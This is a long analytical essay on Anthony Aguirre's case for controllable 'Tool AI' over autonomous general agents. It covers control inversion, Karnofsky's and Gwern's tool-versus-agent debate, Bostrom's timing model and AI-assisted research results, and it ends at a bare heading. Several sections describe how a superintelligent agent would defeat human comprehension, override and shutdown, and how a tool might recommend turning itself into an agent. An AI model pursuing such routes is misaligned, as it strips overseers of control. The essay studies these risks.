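# Anthony Aguirre's case for Tool AI instead of autonomous general agents

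## What Aguirre means by Tool AI

Tool AI is Anthony Aguirre's name for artificial intelligence that remains an instrument people can control. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and now heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that is concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies. He thinks people should build many AI systems, but none that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. He expects the systems without that combination to deliver nearly everything people hope to get from AI.

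Most of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains why companies are racing to build smarter-than-human machines and how governments could stop them. Aguirre calls the limits he wants the Gates. People could build anything inside the Gates, but superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability across most domains) and its nearest precursor would stay outside. A single chapter, *Engineering the future*, makes the positive half of the case and defines Tool AI.

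### Three properties

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence and loosely means AI at human level. Aguirre finds this loose meaning nearly useless because it doesn't specify which human or which task, and computers surpassed us at arithmetic long ago but still trail us at other tasks. He uses AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence and places every system on three scales. Capability, which he calls intelligence, is competence at cognitive tasks. Generality is the range of different tasks one system can do. Autonomy is the ability to keep acting towards a goal without human input or oversight at each step.

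Risk rises as a system combines more of the three properties. Systems with only one are the least troubling, and systems with two are more useful but need serious management. The Gates close off systems that are high in all three. The table sorts the examples that Aguirre gives in the essay and its positive chapter.

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
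| Auction bidding bot | Modest | Narrow | High | Among the least problematic |
| Small language model | Modest | Broad | Low | Among the least problematic |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | Superhuman | One game | Low | Among the least problematic |
| Self-driving car | High at driving | Narrow | High | Existing regulation, no added liability |
| Limited personal assistant | Modest | Broad | High | Lower liability |
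| "Oracle" that only answers questions | High | Broad | Low | Allowed, with major effort to manage it |
| Full AGI | High | Broad | High | Outside the Gates |

The bidding bot can count as Tool AI even though it acts on its own, because Aguirre uses the term more loosely than some earlier writers did. Holden Karnofsky and others had used "tool" for software that advises a person and leaves the action to them. For Aguirre, an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions itself, can be Tool AI if it is weak or narrow enough. His glossary lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among the examples.

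The same glossary entry also defines Tool AI as a combination of general-purpose AI at roughly human level, narrow AI and guaranteed control. This definition is stricter, since a bidding bot with no proven guarantees passes the three-property test but fails this one. The two definitions are consistent if leaving out a property is the easy way to keep control, and a builder must guarantee control when the property is only limited.

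Self-driving cars show that the scales are hard to keep separate. Driving is nominally a narrow task, and fairly small AI systems can do it fairly well. But Keep The Future Human notes that driving reliably enough for the road takes extensive knowledge of the real world, so making a system more capable also makes it more general. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing very hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training "myopic" systems with a limited ability to plan, or engineering oracles to avoid answering questions about what to do. He gives each suggestion one sentence and no evidence, which is weak support for a definition that depends on a property staying absent.

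Aguirre does not think that being a tool makes a system safe. He compares a chainsaw, which can maim people through accidents or attacks but has no inclinations of its own, with a pet tiger, which is dangerous even when its owner does everything right. Calling a system a tool therefore means only that it isn't inherently unsafe. The chapter lists many ways tools could still do harm. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon must at present find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to commit an obvious crime, and a capable, loyal AI could remove all three obstacles. Cheap impersonation would increase fraud. Many people would probably still lose their jobs over a period of years, even with the Gates shut.

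### Autonomy against control

The conflict between autonomy and control was hard to see in early chatbots because they took hardly any actions. Aguirre attributes this partly to design, but mostly to the systems not being good enough to trust with complicated tasks. Errors compound, so a twenty-step task needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed even half the time. By early 2025, companies were spending heavily to overcome this limitation. He cites OpenAI's Deep Research, which carries out multi-step internet research by itself.

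Aguirre also distinguishes between aligned systems and controlled ones. An aligned system behaves in line with what some person or group wants or values, while a controlled system does what the people in charge of it tell it to do. For example, ChatGPT refuses if someone asks for help mixing a poison. Aguirre says this is arguably good, but it is also software declining an explicit instruction, and we would call a toaster broken if it did that. He describes a spectrum from "loyal" systems, which obey their user, to "sovereign" ones, which follow their own goals, even if those goals are benevolent. In his view, autonomy and sovereignty tend to go together, and an agent's autonomy is in tension with its obedience.

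The ChatGPT example supports Aguirre's point less than he suggests. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests, and Aguirre supposes that the company keeps more obedient models for internal use, so the maker may have retained control that the user lacks. His own plan also needs refusals, because he proposes to stop Tool AI from doing the work of the hired chemists with improved versions of the safeguards that chatbots already have. A tool in his sense therefore can't simply obey its user. Some person or institution has to set its limits, and "under human control" doesn't specify which one.

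His argument from speed is better, because it applies even if the machine is perfectly loyal. The chief executive of a large company can't follow everything, but has good staff and so understands the big picture and makes the decisions that count. If everyone else in the company worked a hundred times faster, they would get through a hundred days of business each day. The executive could either make the company wait, and lose to competitors who don't, or approve plans too numerous to read. Aguirre expects most people to approve the plans, and to find it pleasant because the advice will usually be good, which reduces the human role to clicking "yes, go ahead".

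For superintelligence, Aguirre adds differences in complexity, citing the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under this law, roughly, a controller needs as many adjustable controls as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors, with a bylaw requiring the company to do what the fern wants. Aguirre says this approaches a mathematical fact, but admits that the formal results are less thorough and less vetted than those of pure mathematics. The analogy also leaves out controls that only limit a system. A fuse has far less variety than the factory it is wired into, but it works because it limits one quantity and ignores the rest. People can therefore limit a system they can't steer, though it is unclear whether they could find the right quantity to limit in a machine that plans around obstacles.

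Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) extends the argument to power. It breaks meaningful control into five abilities, which are to comprehend the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that a superintelligent agent would defeat these, partly because people would be trying to control a faster and better strategist. Even perfect alignment would not restore control, since the agent would still think faster and more deeply than people do. They would be like an executive living at a fiftieth of the company's pace, who misses about a year of its work in a week away. Commercial and national competition would also weaken any safeguards. As systems gain autonomy, they therefore begin to absorb power instead of granting it to their owners, and the winner of a race to superintelligence decides only who releases it.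 *Control Inversion* allows that formally verified systems, whose properties are mathematically proven, might offer a solution if developers expanded them slowly and with extreme care, but this would require developers to reverse most of their current priorities.

These arguments apply most strongly to superintelligence. Aguirre is less critical of autonomous systems at the level of a human expert. He grants there is a case that they could be manageable, since the world already more or less copes with many clever people who have their own plans. But he objects that developers wouldn't stop there, because competition would push them onward and an AGI could design its successor. The ban on AGI therefore rests largely on a forecast about what AGI leads to, and someone who expects AI to stay at human level for a long time has less reason to accept it.

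### Starting from the problem

Keep The Future Human requires meaningful human control of AI systems inside the Gates. This control has two conditions. First, people must take a central part in what the system does and make the key decisions. Second, anything the system does alone must come with a guarantee that limits its scope of action. For Aguirre, such a guarantee means a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to believe it.

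Aguirre starts with the problem to be solved when he considers which systems to build. To do better nuclear physics, he says, we don't need an artificial nuclear physicist, because we have human ones who need better instruments. The same is true of medical research, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the sort of narrow instrument he has in mind. There are also many possible designs between a narrow program and a fully general one. For example, a developer with a fixed amount of computation might use half for general training and half to make the system excellent at a small family of tasks.

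He sorts the grand aims people give for superintelligence in a similar way. Cures for disease, slower ageing and clean energy are good things that human researchers can pursue with strong tools, though more slowly. Designer organisms and molecular manufacturing would be very hard to manage however they arrived. With superhuman advice and planning, the machine would in effect be telling people what to do rather than inventing something for them to use. These last two aims need the dangerous kind of system almost by definition.

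The method's result depends on who states the problem. A hospital that wants its doctors to miss less would naturally choose a tool, but one that finds doctors too expensive would naturally choose a machine that replaces them. Aguirre says AGI offers this one-for-one replacement of workers and lesser AI does not, and he puts its value in the trillions of dollars a year. So the method leads to tools only with a prior judgement that saving on people is the wrong goal, which Aguirre makes openly.

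Keep The Future Human proposes composite systems for problems that are too broad for any single limited system. In these, several AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor and understand. In a simple example from elsewhere in the essay, one copy of a model drafts several solutions to a mathematical problem, another checks each of them, and a third writes up the result. A person can read what passes between the stages. Individual components may be black boxes, but none comes close to AGI, and only the whole system is both highly capable and highly general. Components could exchange information faster in a code of their own, but Aguirre would give up that speed so that people can read the exchanges.

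Aguirre credits the idea to others. In Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, advanced AI is a collection of bounded services instead of one agent with goals. David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture divides an agent's work among separate parts that people can check. Both take more engineering than training one enormous network. Aguirre adds the economic argument that a legal cap on computation would rule out the enormous network and make the modular approach the practical choice.

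Components can also be combined into an agent, however. The same essay describes how developers do this with a passive language model by wrapping it in software that gives it tools and feeds its outputs back to it. Aguirre estimates a 90% chance that human-level agency will come from combining existing models with known techniques of this sort. Two systems could have identical parts, yet one would be a tool and the other an agent, depending on whether decisions go through a person.

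### From Tool AI to "pro-human" tools

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit, published two scenarios for 2035 by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, one of them a Tool AI world. The institute's *AI Pathways* defines Tool AI as advanced, controllable systems, "often narrow in scope, that speed progress without replacing human judgment". Aguirre was one of thirteen people who gave interviews or comments on the Tool AI scenario, though the institute warns readers not to take the text as any contributor's official position. In the online discussion of the launch, a reader was surprised that nearly all the experts had preferred this future, because only one of 39 votes in the reader's own survey on the same forum had gone to banning AI agents. A project member replied that the experts saw Tool AI as a great solution but mostly an interim one. Aguirre similarly leaves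 room for "more sovereign" systems later, if humanity as a whole chooses them and knows how to build them safely.

The vocabulary changed in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Aguirre endorsed. It contrasts a "race to replace" people with a path of "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". A coalition drafted the text in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration's 33 principles cover off-switches and monopolies, but also childhood, family life, addiction and legal personhood for machines.

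A companion chatbot shows how this changes the definition. It can chat about anything, but it takes no actions in the world and doesn't need much intelligence, so by the three properties it is inside the Gates. Yet if it fosters emotional dependence in a child, it breaks several of the declaration's principles. The new test is based on a system's effect on its user rather than on its capabilities. The declaration made central a concern that the 2025 chapter had raised among its caveats. The chapter described personalised persuasion as a significant threat from permitted AI and called for assistants with a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the user's interests first.

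The declaration is less strict about autonomy than the essay. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but its principles never mention AGI. It requires independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", but does not ban them. It would have people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", whereas Aguirre had wanted them to keep the key decisions. Perhaps a text that Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the American Federation of Teachers could all endorse could not have matched his position exactly.

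Two months later Aguirre returned to the mechanics in an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. The notes to an interview about it, the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, describe races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, and his alternative of purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. The launch announcement, reposted by the computer consultancy Donline (2026) in *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans*, keeps the name Tool AI and now describes such systems as "economically competitive" as well as controllable. It promises an "autonomy-responsibility framework" to make tools the better business choice, and oversight that grows with capability and risk. The announcement therefore still covers autonomy and capability, as in 2025, but has no separate rule for generality. That idea survives mainly in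 the word "purpose-built", which implies that developers choose a task before they build the system.

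## Protein folding, breast screening and the benefits promised without AGI

Aguirre promises that the systems inside the Gates can give people "(almost) everything humanity wants". The "almost" is a significant qualification, because he admits in Keep The Future Human that cures for all diseases would take longer without superintelligence. He calls this a real loss but thinks it would be surprisingly small, because existing general models already understand most requests well enough to be useful, some of the most capable systems are narrow, and human researchers could make a lot of progress with better tools.

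### Protein folding

Aguirre's favourite example is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but working out its shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 they had done this for about 100,000 proteins out of billions of known sequences, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Jumper's team, most of them at DeepMind, built the second version of AlphaFold to predict the shape from the sequence alone.

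The program first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with geometric constraints. For example, the distances between any three points must form a possible triangle. The network then gives coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, along with a confidence score for each part of the chain. In 2020 the team entered the program in a blind test on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

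AlphaFold is narrow because it answers one kind of question, and it takes no actions, so a biologist decides what to do with each answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train AI, classes AlphaFold as a specialised protein model, separate from the more general "language models" of proteins. The line between specialised and general models is blurry, though. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, researchers have adapted AlphaFold to predict which mutations damage a protein and how several chains fit together.

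More than 3 million scientists use AlphaFold, according to Dubach (2026) in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*. Its public database holds about 214 million predicted structures, while the main archive of experimental ones had about 213,000 when Epoch AI counted. Within months of AlphaFold's release, researchers had used it to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, the gateway that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of DeepMind, is running 18 or 19 drug programmes. But a structure is only an early step towards a medicine, and those programmes still have to produce drugs that work in people. Jumper and colleagues also found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that it does much worse on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other chains.

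Aguirre also uses AlphaFold to show how little computation a superhuman tool can need. In a footnote he puts its training at a 100,000th of GPT-4's, which looks about ten times too low. The table *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and a 100,000th of that is about 2 × 10²⁰. Jumper and colleagues trained a model on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 processors for about 11 days. Eight of these cores perform at most about 420 trillion operations a second, so the run used at most about 6.4 × 10²¹. If the hardware ran at a third of its peak, a common assumption in such estimates, the total was about 2 × 10²¹, or a 10,000th of GPT-4's. The whole project used several times more, because the team trained one model to generate extra data and then five final versions.

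His point still holds after the correction, since a few thousandths of GPT-4's computation is very little, and general models have grown since, with xAI's Grok 3 listed in the same table at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. But training a model with little computation doesn't guarantee that its risk is small. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

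It is harder to say how many of the other things people want resemble protein folding. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), Aguirre calls narrow AI more or less a solved problem wherever the builder can find the right measure of success to train on. Protein folding had such a measure because experimenters had spent decades archiving solved structures, and anyone could score a prediction by comparing it with the real shape. Alzheimer's research has no comparable archive of cured patients. Aguirre concedes in the same interview that some abilities may only come from building a general system and telling it to do one thing. His example is poetry, since a program that could write good poems but no essays would probably be very hard to make.

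Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has expressed a similar preference for tools. Dubach quotes him as wishing he had kept AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer". But Hassabis wanted that extra time so that AGI could be developed more slowly and carefully, whereas Aguirre wants to stop before AGI.

### Breast screening

AlphaFold helps researchers, and any benefit to patients comes years later. In breast screening, a narrow tool is already used on patients, and a large randomised trial has measured the results. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the examinations with lower scores, and two read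 those with the highest. Radiologists decided whom to call back.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. This is a sizeable improvement, but some small tumours would never have harmed anyone, so finding more of them isn't automatically a benefit. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better test, because the last screening missed them or they grew quickly after it. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support does no harm to screening and probably improves it, though it doesn't show that fewer women die.

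Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Hospitals could buy the same system to help their doctors miss fewer cancers or to pay for fewer doctors.

People made the medical decisions, but the software decided how many radiologists looked at each image. For most women, it assigned one instead of two. Aguirre's rules allow a machine to make a decision like this alone only with a numerical guarantee. A trial of 106,000 women provides about as good a number as medicine can hope for, but that number took years to get and covers only one task.

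### Mathematics and cryptography

General models produced two of the most striking research results of 2026, which is awkward for Aguirre, who treats AlphaFold as the example to follow. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The disproof shows that it can grow faster than he conjectured. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result, The Decoder reported that month.

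The second result came in July, when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, worked with one researcher to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no damage, and finding the weakness before deployment may have prevented some.

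People took part at the start and end of this work. Erdős posed the geometry problem, and mathematicians checked the answer. A researcher worked with the model on HAWK, and HAWK's designers could judge the attack themselves. People are much less likely to have supervised the steps in between. The HAWK work cost nearly $1,700 an hour, enough to generate far more text than one researcher could read in that time. Long stretches of such work seem to count as autonomous in Aguirre's sense.

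Aguirre could reply that a proof and a description of an attack are both answers, which have no effect on the world until a person uses them. On this view the models were working as "oracles", which he permits under careful management. I would accept this for the geometry result, where the worst likely outcome was a wrong proof. I am less comfortable with it for cryptography, where the same answer helps a defender or an attacker, depending on who gets it first.

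So these results don't show that people need AGI in Aguirre's sense. They do count against the arrangement he described in the Clearer Thinking interview, in which general systems that are "not super intelligent or very autonomous" guide narrow ones. In both cases the general system did the hard part itself. If he wants this kind of benefit, he has to allow very capable general models, which he has conceded may be difficult to keep from becoming autonomous. A legal cap on computation would also have to be high enough for developers to train them.

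With both results, as with protein folding, people can check the answer more easily than they can find it. When this is true, a person can direct a system by choosing the problem and testing the result, even without following the system's work. It is much less true of business strategy or government policy, where people may wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

### Growth and wages

Aguirre bases his case for the economic benefits partly on a remark by Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind. Webb thought that if developers stopped building language models larger than GPT-4 and its early rivals, but kept refining models of that size, what already existed could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". This is one economist's guess, and Aguirre gives no calculation to support it.

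The growth has been slow to appear. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending money on AI rather than from using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Webb may still be right, since he was talking about decades, and businesses often take years to reorganise around a new technology. But more than three years after GPT-4, with far stronger models on sale, there is little evidence for his forecast. The same figures also count against the view that the economy is held back by a lack of more capable AI. If businesses are getting only small gains from the models they have, the main limit is probably how people use them, and a more powerful model wouldn't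 necessarily fix that.

On wages, Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise as machines take over parts of jobs and then collapse once machines can do too much. Suppose software takes over nine of ten equally long steps in a job. A worker who does only the tenth can produce ten times as much, so an hour of that worker's time is worth more, provided customers want the extra output. Once software takes over the tenth step too, the worker adds nothing that the software can't, so the worker can earn no more than it costs to run the software. Productivity keeps rising throughout. Aguirre concludes that closing the Gates gets us "the productivity without the vanished human wages".

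This inference is too quick, because the model has a turning point but nothing shows that it falls at the Gates. Aguirre expects tools to displace a great many workers over a period of years, and he wants income support for them. The proviso about customers also matters, because a screening programme invites a fixed number of women. If a radiologist's reading takes 44% less time, the same radiologist can cover nearly 1.8 times as many women, so the programme may need fewer radiologists. Partial automation can raise wages across an economy while lowering them in the jobs it reaches first. The modelling does support the weaker claim that workers would be better off in a world of tools than in one where machines can do everything.

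### The cost of waiting

Even if AGI does offer something enormous that tools can't provide, Aguirre argues that we can get it later. If humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, he says, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas if it rushes, everyone could die.

"Almost everyone" is wrong if the wait is long, because about 60 million people die each year. A twenty-year delay would exclude well over a billion people, most of whom are alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on those people. He is responding to calls for a ban or pause in general, chiefly the one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who would also be in danger without it, and rejects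 the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any *x* below about 97%. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only added 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33%.

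Nobody has to choose between now and never, however, and most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. A rough version of the timing problem fits in a few lines. Sixty million deaths a year is about 0.7% of the people alive. Assume that superintelligence, if it went well, would prevent all of them. A year's delay then costs 0.7% of humanity, and it is worth it if it cuts the risk of killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. (The bar is really a little lower, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway.)

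This condition is easy to meet if the risk is large and people are making progress on it. Say the risk today is 20% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by two points, nearly three times the loss from waiting, and further delay remains worthwhile for about ten years, by which time the risk is down to 7%. If each year's work halved the risk, waiting would be worthwhile for only four years. If it removed only a hundredth, the first year would cut the risk by 0.2 points, too little to justify waiting. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his models, where the best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still real. It is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high.

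Bostrom's models support shorter waits than this sum does, partly because they assume more deaths per year of delay. He gives everyone a constant chance of dying, so an average of 40 years left means that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% a year. The true rate is lower because so many people are young and will mostly die decades from now. For a short delay, his assumption overstates the deaths more than threefold. If each year of waiting counts as a loss of 2.5 points, the example that justified a ten-year wait no longer justifies a wait of even one year.

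The largest omission from the sum is everyone who might be born later. Extinction would prevent all future generations, while a delay would harm them very little, so anyone who gives them much weight will accept a far longer wait. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately and cites his earlier work, which found that even very long delays could be worthwhile when future generations are counted. The sum also counts all deaths equally, though a child killed in a failed launch loses a whole ordinary life and a dying 90-year-old loses mainly the chance of a much longer one. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should therefore want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. The sum also leaves out outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which are a large part of what Aguirre fears.

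Another assumption is that a year's delay would be used well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong: work could move to secret programmes, hardware could keep improving so that progress leaps when the pause ends, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. Olle Haggstrom still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has less time to wait than most.

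Bostrom and Aguirre disagree most about where to stop. Bostrom, whose slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would often have developers move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. Aguirre would stop before anyone has such a system, since he doesn't believe that companies and governments in a race would hold off deploying it. If he is right, Bostrom's short pause is unlikely to happen. But the years without AGI that Aguirre wants would reduce the risk more slowly than he needs if Bostrom is right about safety research.

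Tool AI could also change how many deaths result from delaying superintelligence. Bostrom allows that a breakthrough against ageing, from weaker AI or from ordinary medicine, could push the best launch date back considerably. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he suggests, waiting 50 years for a safer system might lead to no more deaths than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that systems short of AGI would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world. A superintelligence's treatments would also need trials and manufacturing, though in his models mortality falls as soon as it launches successfully. That lag doesn't reduce the deaths caused by waiting, since launching a year later would still delay the whole fall in mortality by a year. Tools reduce those deaths only if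 they lower the death rate before the launch. If they cut deaths by a third, the safety gain needed to justify a year's delay would drop from 0.7 points to a little under 0.5.

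## Google Maps, fast trading and the argument that tools become agents

The benefits of Tool AI last only as long as people keep using it as a tool instead of turning it into an agent. The dispute over whether they would is older than Aguirre's essay and began with the example of Google Maps.

### Google Maps

Holden Karnofsky was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell when he reviewed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit worried about superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected a kind of AI that has no goals at all. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

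Karnofsky reduced the difference between tools and agents to one step. Both first use a data set to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions score well.

Programmers can always choose the tool version if they can separate the two steps, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all software. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could answer by itself on television or show its best candidate answers with a score for each. He expected AGI to be similar, and thought a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

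One objection was that good calculations need data, and gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool works with the data it has and, if more would help, tells people what to collect and why. He added that, over time, programmers could let it skip human review at steps that had proved reliable. But sensible exemptions like these are how a tool gradually turns into an agent.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who began *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016, doubts that even Google Maps is a tool. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and their phones report the results back to Google. Gwern assumes the company also experiments constantly on its users to increase usage. He calls this arrangement a "secret agent" that pursues web traffic and advertising revenue. The label fits Google and its software together better than the software alone,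 since Google's staff choose what to maximise. But he is right that people don't control the traffic just by approving each route.

Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new shortcut makes everyone's journey slower. In the textbook example, 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If an app then reveals an instant link between the two narrow roads, everyone takes both, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver acting alone can do better, because switching to a wide road would make the journey 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

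The app could get everyone back to 65 minutes by sending half the drivers down each of the old routes. But any one driver could then finish in about 40 minutes by ignoring the assigned route, so the app would have to control the cars instead of just giving advice. People would have a good reason to turn this tool into an agent, even though it had given every driver a correct answer.

### People as the slow step

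Gwern's economic argument is that people slow down any process they have to supervise. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than before, then

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, *h* is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The true fraction would be much higher, because a person takes about a quarter of a second to react, 25,000 times as long as a program that trades in ten microseconds.

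In slower work, better tools increase the reward for turning them into agents. People might take only 10% of the time a job needs, so removing them at the start would save only that much. If a machine then does the rest 100 times faster, the whole job goes 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9 times, faster. People now account for 92% of the time that remains, and removing them would make the job another 12 times faster.

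Trading firms have mostly taken people out of individual trades, and this can lead to large losses. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. Gwern doesn't find this surprising, since no firm could run enough human checks to catch such a fault in time and still be profitable.

Human involvement can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games.

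Amdahl's law gives less reason to remove people from a process when something else is the slow step. In a clinical trial, for example, taking doctors out of the decisions wouldn't make patients respond sooner. Aguirre's definition also works better for trading than Karnofsky's. A trading program acts by itself but does only one thing, so Aguirre can allow it, like the auction bidding bot, if someone guarantees a limit on what it can lose. The economic argument is a bigger problem for him in work that needs broad ability as well as speed.

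### Actions that improve answers

Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, which would matter even to people who don't need fast results. Learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which parts of an input to examine, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. A system that learns to make these choices well should outperform one that can't make them.

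Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point. It needs roughly 100 readings at random temperatures to locate the melting point to within 1% of the range. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can halve the remaining range with every reading, and seven are enough. In general, for a permitted error ε, choosing the temperatures reduces the number of readings from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε). Gwern cites results of this kind, as well as AlphaGo, which learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

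Much of Gwern's evidence, however, concerns choices inside a computation, which Aguirre does not need to forbid. AlphaGo, which is on his list of the least troubling systems, acted on a simulated board during training, but the finished program only plays Go. AlphaFold's network gives some parts of its input more weight than others, but it only predicts protein shapes.

Human approval often adds little time to experiments in the real world. If an experiment takes a week and a person needs an hour to approve it, approval adds 0.6% to the total. Karnofsky's tool, which recommends what data to collect and then waits for approval, would lose almost no time in such a case.

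Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do everything a tool can.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible systems rather than the ones developers actually train. Gwern grants that a real agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. The proof also assumes that developers have solved the problem that makes people want tools, which is getting the agent to choose by the same *V* as its user. If the agent chooses by something slightly different, its extra options include ways to do harm that the tool never had.

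Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on markets or training. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might just call for people to consult the AI often and always take its advice.

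A route planner can't produce this plan, because all its options are roads. Armstrong's tool must be general enough to include itself among the means it considers, and somebody has to accept what it proposes. In the discussion under his post, a defender of the argument said it held in a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each little change seems like a good idea at the time. Such gradual change doesn't require the machine to devise a plan, and it is closer to what has happened since.

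### From predicting text to rewriting software

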